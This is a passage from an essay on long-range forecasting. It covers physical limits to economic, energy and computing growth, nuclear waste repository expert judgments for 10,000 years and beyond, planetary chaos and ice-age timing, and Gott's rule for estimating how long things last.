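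The first study tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. Some participants were paid for accuracy in the ordinary way, some were paid by reciprocal scoring, and a control group had neither incentive. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. In a second study, separate teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many lives different policies would save in the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy, but the teams' estimates were similar.

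The first study is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder on short-term questions, where there are facts to find. It is much weaker evidence that the method would help with a question about the year 10,000, because more effort helps only if it can uncover relevant facts. Agreement between the teams in the second study doesn't show that they were right either, because they had read the same research and could have shared its mistakes.

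The method also discourages unusual opinions. A forecaster who has good reason to put a probability at 30 percent, but expects the other panel to say 80, scores higher by answering 80. In the extreme case, if both panels were asked for the year of the singularity and everyone wrote 2045 because they had heard of Kurzweil's prediction, they would all get a perfect score.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching another panel's forecast, so the choice of panel can matter as much as the question. In 2022, Karger and others ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and used reciprocal scoring for some of the long-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert at 6 percent. The two groups stayed far apart after months of discussion, so a forecaster should have answered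 6 percent if rewarded for matching the experts, but 1 percent if rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

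## What physics allows by the year 10,000 and beyond

Anyone can check today whether a forecast for the year 10,000 breaks a law of physics, even though its accuracy won't be known for almost eight thousand years. Physics limits energy use, computing and travel regardless of who will be alive or what they will want. These limits are very high, but steady growth reaches them sooner than most people would guess.

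### Two percent a year for 8,000 years

If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year from 2026 to the year 10,000, it grows for 7,974 years, by a factor of

1.02⁷⁹⁷⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁶⁸.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares numbers of this size with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He divides a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, by the mass of a hydrogen atom and gets about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. At 2 percent growth a year, every atom would have to support an economy as large as today's by about the year 10,130. The date is somewhat earlier if only actual atoms are counted, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter. Its stars and gas contain roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to support three or four of today's economies in the year 10,000. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year could keep doing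 so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20.

Some readers replied that an economy consists of value, not matter, and people could keep making better music, medicine and games from the same atoms. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is conceivable and works out how valuable things would have to become. He supposes that one perfect second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that 10⁷⁰ people, one for each atom in the galaxy, each live through a year of such seconds. A year has about 32 million seconds, so their year is worth 3 × 10⁷⁷ of today's economies. (Karnofsky's own total is ten times higher because he overcounts the seconds, but this makes little difference.) At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that size in about 9,000 years.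 After another 1,200 years at the same rate, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

Karnofsky says that this is not a mathematical proof. The argument also assumes that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of what people value. Statisticians calculate growth by comparing each year with the one before, so they could report 2 percent for thousands of years without anyone valuing the last year 10⁶⁸ times as much as the first. Such growth has no obvious physical limit, but a forecaster couldn't infer much about technology from it. Even *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2 percent growth for 8,200 years seems infeasible.

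### Energy and the Kardashev scale

Energy is easier to reason about, because a watt is the same in every century. People now use about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times as much. If energy use rises tenfold every century, or by about 2.3 percent a year, it reaches the Sun's whole output after

100 × log₁₀(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 1,330 years.

In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by their energy use. Type I uses power on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. Astronomers often use a formula that also gives values in between:

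K = (1/10) log₁₀(P/10⁶),

where P is the power in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts, Type II 10²⁶ and Type III 10³⁶, and humanity is at 0.73. Each tenfold rise adds 0.1, so a civilisation whose energy use rises tenfold every century goes up one type every thousand years.

| Energy use | Watts | K | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 2026 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 2300 |
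| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 2420 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 3350 |
| All stars in the Milky Way | 10³⁸ | 3.2 | 4490 |
| All stars in the visible universe | 2 × 10⁴⁹ | 4.3 | 5620 |

The last two rows use star counts from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) and assume every star is as bright as the Sun. Most stars are dimmer, but if the average star had only a tenth of the Sun's brightness, the dates would be just one century earlier. Known physics rules out both dates anyway, since nothing can cross the galaxy in 2,500 years.

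### Waste heat

If people stay on Earth, waste heat would limit their energy use about a thousand years before they could use the Sun's whole output. Nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that this heat now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 trapped by the greenhouse gases that people have added. Waste heat is negligible today, but it grows with energy use even if nobody burns fossil fuels.

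The Earth has to radiate away as much energy as it receives, and its radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The warming is therefore

ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1],

where Q is the waste heat per square metre, T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), S is the incoming sunlight of 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

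Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. Computer models suggest that a swift warming of 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and with warming of about 42°C the planet could lose much of its water. The formula gives waste heat of 20 watts per square metre for the first threshold and 172 for the second. If waste heat grows tenfold every century, it would reach these levels around 2300 and 2390. If it grows 1 percent a year, the dates would be around 2655 and 2870.

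Technical fixes don't gain much time. Cutting waste heat by 90% would delay each date by one century. A shade in space could offset the warming, but even if it blocked all the sunlight, waste heat would replace the lost warmth by about 2400. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but on this growth path energy demand would exceed the available sunlight after 2420.

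Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet can reach only K = 0.85 to 0.9. This seems too low, probably because of a unit error. K = 0.9 corresponds to 2 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by only 0.6°C according to their formula. Warming reaches the 6°C threshold at almost exactly K = 1.

Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. A civilisation whose energy use keeps growing eventually has to ruin its planet, stop growing or move the activity into space. This is true of any steady percentage growth, though slower growth delays the choice.

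### The limits of computers

A civilisation could also hold its energy use steady and get more computing out of every joule. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a chip uses a trillionth of a joule on a calculation that erases a thousand bits, engineers could make it about 350,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit. This would take about 37 years if efficiency doubled every two years. They could go further by cooling the chip or by designing calculations that can run backwards, so they erase almost nothing.

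Physics also limits the speed of computation. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived the figure that Fox's timeline uses for 2220. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and the computer can store about 10³¹ bits. If a kilogram of today's best hardware performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaching that maximum would take 119 doublings, or about 240 years at one doubling every two years.

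According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for a computer that works in parallel and by a factor of a billion for one that performs its operations one after another. A more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. These corrections are large, but computing power that doubles every two years grows by a factor of a billion in 60 years.

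In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated how much computing any civilisation could ever do. They considered self-copying machines that spread out at close to the speed of light, turn the matter they find into energy and beam it home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, most galaxies are too far away for their energy ever to arrive, and the total received could be at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The same expansion produces extremely faint radiation, and no computer can stay colder than this radiation without using energy for cooling. Dividing the available energy by kT ln 2 at the radiation's temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated a similar number of operations for everything in the observable universe since it began.

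Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, the time needed for 399 doublings from a single bit at one every eighteen months. The real limit must come earlier, because today's computers already process far more than one bit. The machines would also need billions of years to collect the energy for that much computation, and in 600 years they could travel no more than 600 light years.

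### How far anyone can get

The speed of light also limits growth rates. If ships leave in 2026 at light speed, the volume of space they have reached after t years is

V = (4/3)π(ct)³,

where c is the speed of light. This volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 2 percent a year after 150 years, 1 percent after 300 and 0.04 percent by the year 10,000. The number of stars grows even more slowly, because most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a thin disc. Once the ships have passed through it from top to bottom, they find new stars only in proportion to the square of time.

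The next table gives rough estimates of the number of stars that ships leaving now could reach by the year 10,000. The estimates assume 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun and fewer above and below the Milky Way's disc.

| Speed | Distance in light years | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical rocket | 0.3 | None |
| 1 percent of light speed | 80 | 8,000 |
| 10 percent | 800 | 6 million |
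| 50 percent | 4,000 | 350 million |
| Light speed | 7,974 | 1.5 billion |

No real ship could match the last row, and even that row covers less than 1 percent of the stars in the Milky Way. If news of an arrival must reach Earth by the year 10,000, a ship near light speed can go only half as far.

Under known physics, energy use cannot keep growing by 2.3 percent a year until the year 10,000. A civilisation that captured all the light of those 1.5 billion stars would use 6 × 10³⁵ watts, just short of Type III. Reaching that level by the year 10,000 from today's 20 terawatts would require average growth of only 0.65 percent a year. A very advanced civilisation might use the stars' matter faster than the stars do, but even if it turned all of that matter into energy in a single year, the average would rise only to about 1 percent.

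The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light years across. Crossing it takes at least 100,000 years, or a million at a tenth of light speed. Settling it could take much longer, because ships have to stop and build more ships. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a range of 50 million to one billion years for fairly slow ships, and Balbi and Lingam give 10 million to one billion. Nothing could reach the Andromeda galaxy within a million years, because it is 2.5 million light years away.

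### How fast machines could build machines

The limits allow very fast growth for a short time if AI systems can do all the work that people do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow with existing production methods. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it owns. He replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can manufacture like any other product. He then used John von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

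Binder calculates that the physical output of an automated economy would double about once a year. It could grow this quickly because it would reinvest nearly everything, whereas people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. The first doubling of the whole economy would take several years, because there are few robots now and factories must still build the machines that make them.

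In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder allows the economy to switch to cheaper and faster production methods, and his central estimate falls to four to eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because its equipment takes the longest to produce enough to replace itself.

The calculation shows what the machinery could do if somebody ran it for maximum growth, but it doesn't predict that anybody will. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. A reader of that part calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. Binder replies to such worries that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would do little to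 slow growth. This is a good answer for metals that are plentiful or have substitutes, but a price from 2017 doesn't show what a metal would cost after a thousandfold increase in demand. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out, but in the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?* he argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to keep holding back.

Present robot production offers only a rough check. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that factories made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months from a tiny base. They also made 570,000 robotic arms, but that output doubles only every eight years. Sudden wartime demand has raised growth rates in comparable industries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. All these figures are for factories that people run, so they don't test Binder's main assumption.

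Living things are another comparison, since they already copy themselves from raw materials. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, uses the doubling times of organisms as a guide to what machines might achieve. One reader objected that evolution has not necessarily found the fastest possible design.

If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would reach Type I after nine years and the Sun's total power after 44. The roughly 2,000 stars within 50 light years would allow only 11 more doublings, and a ship at light speed would need 50 years to reach the furthest of them, so growth at this speed would have to end within a human lifetime.

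### Taking Mercury apart

To capture the Sun's whole output, a civilisation would have to surround it with collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg work out how to build them from the planet Mercury. They start from two general assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including making things that copy themselves, and that they can automate any task they can perform. The calculation itself has five more:

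1. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors becomes useful power at Mercury.
2. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
3. A tenth of the power lifts material into space, and the rest goes to processing it or to waste.
4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts, of which 300 million are available for lifting material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes 9 million joules, so the first square kilometre lifts 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that is enough to build about 670 square kilometres of collectors, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Each five-year round therefore multiplies the area by about 670. Surrounding the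 Sun takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which is less than 670⁶, so six rounds, or 30 years, are enough. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more detailed simulation, construction takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If each round multiplied the collectors by only 10 instead of 670, the project would take 17 rounds, or 85 years. The result does depend heavily on the assumption of full automation, because energy is the only limit on growth in the calculation. The mines, factories and launchers would also have to multiply 670-fold every five years, and the five assumptions don't include a way to do this. Binder's tables include the machines needed to make machines, but only for factories on Earth.

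### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg then consider sending probes to other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself from local material. They assume that this machine weighs 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighing about a gram can already build an oak tree. The collectors power launchers that are 50 percent efficient, and each probe carries a rocket only for slowing down. The last two columns of the table show how long the collectors would have to power the launches, first with the 30-gram machine and then with a 500-tonne one.

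| Rocket | Speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | 30 grams | 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title therefore depend on using the 30-gram machine. The heavier machine is based on a 1980 design with much more cautious assumptions, and using it would make the fusion launches alone last until after the year 13,000.

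Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. A probe at 99 percent of light speed would not survive hitting even a tiny grain. They calculate that about 31 probes must leave for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they allow for 40. But this number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31¹⁰, or about 800 trillion, probes per galaxy. Ships that travel more slowly or only within the Milky Way could use much less ambitious designs. The probes would take billions of years to reach the furthest galaxies, so the year 10,000 and even the year one million come very early in this plan.

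### High ceilings and no floor

Karnofsky concludes that the present is a very unusual time. Growth at today's rate can't last more than about another 82 centuries, so this century is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing in all of history. Growth could slow, accelerate until it reaches physical limits, or end in a collapse. If it accelerates, the fast period will be short, and almost all the time until the year 10,000 will come after it.

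This is a strong argument against any timeline in which energy use or computing power grows at a constant rate for thousands of years. It relies on thermodynamics and relativity, which physicists have tested for more than a century, although nobody can rule out a discovery that changes them. It doesn't help us choose between Karnofsky's three possibilities, and it sets no minimum for energy use or computing power. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach his limits, however clever they are. Physics allows a world that still uses 20 terawatts in the year 10,000 as well as one that has surrounded the Sun with collectors.

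## Safety assessments and natural forecasts over 10,000 to a million years

Almost any level of technology is physically possible in the year 10,000, but people who plan nuclear waste repositories need more specific forecasts. Some of the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Before a repository can open in the United States, its builders must calculate how much radioactive material will escape. The result depends partly on whether anyone will drill into the repository after people have forgotten what it contains.

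### Sixteen experts on the next 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, near Carlsbad, New Mexico, lies 655 metres underground in a bed of salt. The US government built it for waste from nuclear weapons work, mostly material contaminated with plutonium. Under a standard that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1985, the Department of Energy had to show that the plant was unlikely to release more than a set amount of radioactive material in 10,000 years. The department had to consider anything with at least a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in that time, and it could count on guards for only the first century. A court struck down this part of the standard in 1987, but the department and New Mexico agreed to keep following it.

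Calculations suggested that nothing would escape from the store for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it. But someone drilling for oil or gas could bring waste straight to the surface. Sandia National Laboratories (2020), which works on the safety calculations, still lists accidental human intrusion as the main way radioactive material could escape.

No experiment can show how often people will drill in New Mexico in the year 9000, so Sandia asked experts to estimate it. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the procedure. Professional societies, government agencies and public interest groups supplied 126 nominations. Seventy of the nominees expressed interest, and three university professors chose sixteen of them. Each team mixed disciplines such as physics, law and sociology, but its members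 lived near each other. The experts visited the site and learned how to state probabilities. Each then spent about two weeks on the problem before they met again to give their estimates.

The four teams divided up the future in different ways:

- The Boston team started from ways of breaking into the store and worked back to the societies that might do it. It also wrote stories, including one about a society dominated by people who reject science as we practise it.
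- The Southwest team considered technical knowledge that steadily grows, steadily declines, or is lost and regained in a "seesaw". It gave the United States a one-in-1,000 chance of controlling the site throughout the 10,000 years.
- The Washington A team looked at how people use resources. Its four futures were continued growth, a radical increase, a breakdown through war or political upheaval, and a steady state with extensive recycling.
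- The Washington B team combined different levels of wealth and technology, government control, climate and resource prices. It also considered an attack by extraterrestrials but thought it too unlikely to affect the result.

| Team | Chance of more advanced technology in the far future | Chance that people break into the waste within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 80% | 4% by drilling for oil and gas; no total |
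| Southwest | 48% | 8% |
| Washington A | No estimate | 41% |
| Washington B | 90% | 1% by drilling for oil and gas, 3% by scientific digs; no total |

Hora and colleagues average the three figures in the technology column to a little over 70 percent, but Washington B's far-future category also included technology at today's level. The risk of an accident doesn't simply rise or fall as technology improves. In the Southwest team's estimate, three quarters of the risk comes from a "seesaw" future, in which a society loses its technology, forgets the store and then learns to drill again. People who lose their technology for good can't drill that deep, and people whose technology keeps improving would probably detect the waste first. The team gave the seesaw future a probability of about 44 percent, with a 14 percent chance of an accident if it happened, for a combined probability of 6 percent.

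The two teams that gave a total differed by a factor of five, and members of the same team sometimes disagreed even more. Three members of the Boston team later supplied drilling rates for wells that pump industrial waste underground. These rates implied chances of 1, 29 and 82 percent that such a well would hit the store. One Boston member gave an 85 percent chance that an advanced society would still have precise knowledge of the site after 3,000 years or more, and another gave zero. One expert on the Washington A team first put the chance of an accident at 7 percent, but his answers to more detailed questions implied 70 percent. He had first assumed that guards would probably protect the site for many centuries, but for the detailed questions he assumed there would be no guards.

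Hora and colleagues did not combine the teams' probabilities, because the teams had defined the accidents differently. They thought the list of ways people might break in was perhaps more valuable than the probabilities. That seems right, since an engineer can address an overlooked kind of accident but can't do much with a probability that moves from 7 to 70 percent when one assumption changes.

### Warning people who speak no known language

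Two of the four teams suggested considering no marker, because a monument might attract curious people. The Boston team thought archaeologists would be fifty times as likely to break in if the store survived as a myth as they would be if everyone had forgotten it.

A second panel designed the warnings. Its members included archaeologists, a linguist, the artist Jon Lomberg and the astronomer Frank Drake, who had searched for radio signals from other civilisations. The panel's report, Trauth, Hora and Guzowski's *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (1993), lists seven principles, the first of which is that the site must be marked. It recommends truthful messages in several languages, pictures and scientific diagrams, at several levels of detail; markers made of materials that nobody would want to reuse; and records of the site in other countries. One of the panel's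 two teams also proposed frightening landscapes, such as a field of giant stone thorns, to convey that "this place is not a place of honor" to people who couldn't read.

The Energy Department planned to use expert judgment in its safety calculation. According to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, the estimates covered future societies, the chance that markers would survive and the chance that surviving markers would deter people. For example, if markers had a 70 percent chance of surviving to some date and surviving markers stopped 60 percent of drillers, the markers would prevent 42 percent of accidents at that date.

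The EPA chose a simpler method. Its 1996 criteria required the department to assume that the future would resemble the present in everything except geology, water and climate, and to base its drilling rate on the previous hundred years in the surrounding basin. When the agency certified the plant in 1998, it also refused to assume that markers would prevent any drilling.

The change of method raised the estimated number of boreholes more than a hundredfold. Boston and Washington B had expected drilling for oil and gas to end within 300 to 500 years, which led to an estimate of about one borehole for every three square kilometres over 10,000 years. The 1996 method gave about 47 per square kilometre. It assumes that people will still be drilling for oil in the year 9000, which hardly anyone believes, but this assumption makes the safety test harder to pass, so the result doesn't depend on guessing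 correctly when drilling will stop.

Present conditions also change. The Boston team noted that exploratory drilling was becoming less successful and expected it to decline rapidly. Instead, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made the Permian Basin, where the plant lies, the most productive oil region in the United States. By 2019, the drilling rate used in the safety calculation had roughly doubled.

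### From 10,000 years to a million at Yucca Mountain

The government planned a separate repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada for waste that was more radioactive, including spent fuel from power stations. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) explains that Congress told the agency in 1992 to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences and then set safety standards.

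In 1995 the academy reported that it had found no scientific reason to stop the calculation at 10,000 years, because the largest doses might come much later, after the waste containers had corroded. The geology of the site was stable enough for a calculation covering about a million years. But the academy saw no scientific basis for predicting how people would live, or how likely they were to drill into the waste, even over 10,000 years. It therefore recommended setting the human assumptions by public rulemaking and testing how well the store would withstand a specified drilling accident. In effect, it rejected the kind of estimate that the sixteen experts had made for New Mexico.

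The EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years in its 2001 standard, partly because uncertainty grows with time. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit, ruling that it wasn't consistent with the academy's findings, as the law required. The EPA proposed a revision in August 2005 and issued the final rule in 2008. The rule limits the dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after disposal. The proposal would have allowed 350 millirem a year in the later period. For comparison, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

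The assessment period became a hundred times longer, but the assumptions about people did not change. *How must DOE take into account the changes that will occur*, section 197.15 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the Energy Department from projecting changes in society or "increases or decreases of human knowledge or technology". The department must assume that all of these stay as they were when it applied for a licence in June 2008, so in the calculation someone who drinks the local groundwater in the year 1,000,000 has the technology of 2008. It must, however, vary geology, water and climate within cautious but reasonable limits. *Required characteristics of the reference biosphere*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would license the store, contains almost the same instruction.

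Regulators knew it was unrealistic to hold technology fixed, but they had no evidence for choosing any other future, and whoever was free to choose one could decide the result. Suppose a leaking store would cause 100 deaths from cancer with present medicine. An applicant who put the chance of a cure at 95 percent could count only five expected deaths, and a store that leaked twenty times as much would look no worse than the original did without a cure. One of the New Mexico teams, the Southwest team, was similarly optimistic. It put the chance that someone would make the waste harmless at 95 to 99 percent if technology kept improving. Opponents of a store could equally assume a future in which medicine had collapsed.

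Fixing the assumption by law prevents both sides from doing this. It also stops people today from excusing their own waste by relying on inventions that may never arrive. But the resulting forecast is conditional, and it could be too low if future people used far more local groundwater or were more easily harmed by radiation. The Energy Department calculated a highest average dose of about 2 millirem a year within the million years, far below the limit. Its calculation forecasts the behavior of corrosion, rock and water, but assumes people like those of 2008. The government stopped funding the project in 2011 and has never put any waste there.

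### Planets and chaos

Astronomers can forecast much further ahead than this when they know the laws that govern a system and have good measurements of its present state. The motion of the planets is the best case, but even there the forecasts have a limit. Each planet pulls on all the others, and in 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar showed that the inner planets move chaotically. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting positions lead to paths that separate exponentially. For the Earth, an initial error d₀ grows roughly as

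d(T) = d₀ × 10^(T/10),

where T is the time in millions of years. The table shows what happens to an error of 15 metres.

| Years ahead | Error in the Earth's position |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 19 metres |
| 10 million | 150 metres |
| 50 million | 1,500 kilometres |
| 100 million | 150 million kilometres |

The last figure is as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the calculation can no longer predict the Earth's position. Making the initial measurement ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only another 10 million years. In 2011, Laskar and his colleagues found that even this gain eventually stops. The large asteroids Ceres and Vesta sometimes pass close to each other, which makes their paths unpredictable much sooner, and their small pull on the planets makes the planets' orbits uncertain too. As a result, nobody can calculate the exact shape of the Earth's orbit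 more than about 60 million years ahead.

Beyond that, astronomers can still give probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, with Mercury's starting positions differing by less than a metre. In about 1 percent of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or fall into the Sun. Laskar and Gastineau could not say whether or when this will happen in the real Solar System.

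Chaos hardly affects astronomical forecasts over one million years, so Wikipedia's far-future timeline can give precise dates for many astronomical events. By contrast, the experts who considered the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico couldn't agree on whether people would remember it.

### The next ice age

Forecasts of ice ages rely on the same orbital calculations, but also on the behavior of ice, oceans and air, which is harder to predict. The tilt of the Earth's axis varies over about 41,000 years. The axis also wobbles, so the season when the Earth is closest to the Sun changes over a cycle of about 21,000 years. The shape of the orbit changes over about 100,000 years. Together these cycles alter how much summer sunlight reaches the far north. If summers there are too cool to melt the winter snow, ice sheets begin to grow.

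In 2025, Stephen Barker of Cardiff University and his co-authors compared these cycles with a million-year climate record from the shells of tiny sea creatures. Shells that old are hard to date precisely, so they looked at the shape of each warming and cooling instead. They found that the wobble mattered most for the start of each thaw, and the tilt for the return of the ice. A simple rule based on the three cycles can identify when each ice age of the past 900,000 years ended. Because the tilt is now decreasing, they concluded that the next ice age would naturally begin within about 10,000 years.

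The rule matches many past cycles, which is good evidence that the timing isn't random. But in 2016, Andrey Ganopolski, Ricarda Winkelmann and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber reached a different date from the same orbit. They calculated that with eighteenth-century carbon dioxide levels, the present warm period would probably last another 50,000 years. The orbit is now nearly circular, so northern summers don't get as cool as they did before earlier ice ages, and a small difference in carbon dioxide can determine whether the ice grows.

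Both forecasts describe a world without industrial emissions. Barker and his co-authors think an ice age in 10,000 years is now very unlikely, because people have already changed the climate too much. In the 2016 calculation, emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon would delay it by at least 100,000 years. People have already released about 700 billion, and at the present rate would reach 1,000 billion in roughly 25 years. The orbital part of the forecast is still correct, but about three centuries of burning coal, oil and gas have probably prevented the ice age it predicted.

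Like the forecasts of natural events in Fox's timeline, all these forecasts assume that nobody interferes, which is safer to assume for some events than for others. People have already changed the date of the next ice age unintentionally. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The Earth's orbit is much harder to change. Moving the Earth 1 percent further from the Sun would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 40 billion years. The Sun emits that much in nineteen hours, however, so if people ever surround it with collectors, the Earth's position a million years from now will depend on how they use the energy.

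## Estimates of how long humanity and its institutions will last

Forecasts of what people will do with the Sun's energy can come true only if humanity survives long enough. Some researchers estimate how long humanity will last from little more than how long it has lasted so far, or how many people have been born. They do not predict any particular war, epidemic or invention.

### Gott's rule

In 1969, J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, he had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had no reason to think his holiday fell at a special moment in the Wall's life, so there was an even chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence. If a quarter of its life had passed, it would stand for another three times its current age, and if three quarters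 had passed, for another third of its current age. He told a friend that there was a 50 percent chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, made this into a general rule. Let t be a thing's age, T the total time it will last, and X = t/T the share of its life that has passed. If we observe it at a random moment, X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The future is T − t = t(1/X − 1), which is at least Y times the past when X is at most 1/(1 + Y). So

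P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y).

The probability that the future will last more than Y times as long as the past is 39/40 for Y = 1/39 and 1/40 for Y = 39. Subtracting the second from the first gives 95 percent confidence that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

The same formula gives something t years old a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. The table applies it to five things Gott has made predictions about.

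| | Age in 2026 | To 2100 | To 3000 | To 10,000 | Another million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | 65 | 47% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| United States | 250 | 77% | 20% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Oxford University | about 930 | 93% | 49% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Christianity | about 2,000 | 96% | 67% | 20% | 0.2% |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 200,000 | 99.96% | 99.5% | 96% | 17% |

If the rule is right, humanity will very probably reach the year 10,000, and most of its present institutions will not.

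### Broadway shows and old dogs

On the day his 1993 article appeared, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. The predictions held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one case undecided, a success rate of about 95 percent.

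These tests are easier to pass than they look, because the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. For a show that has run for 100 days, the prediction is correct if the show closes between three days and almost eleven years later. The Berlin Wall prediction had a narrower range, but it was a single success with a 50% chance of being right.

The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008). He accepts that in a large sample chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives, but he considers this trivial. He argues that it doesn't give a particular member of known age an even chance of doubling that age. The estimate should instead start from prior beliefs about how long such things last and rule out the durations shorter than the known age. By Gott's rule, which uses only the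 age, a one-month-old baby has a 2.5 percent chance of dying within a day.

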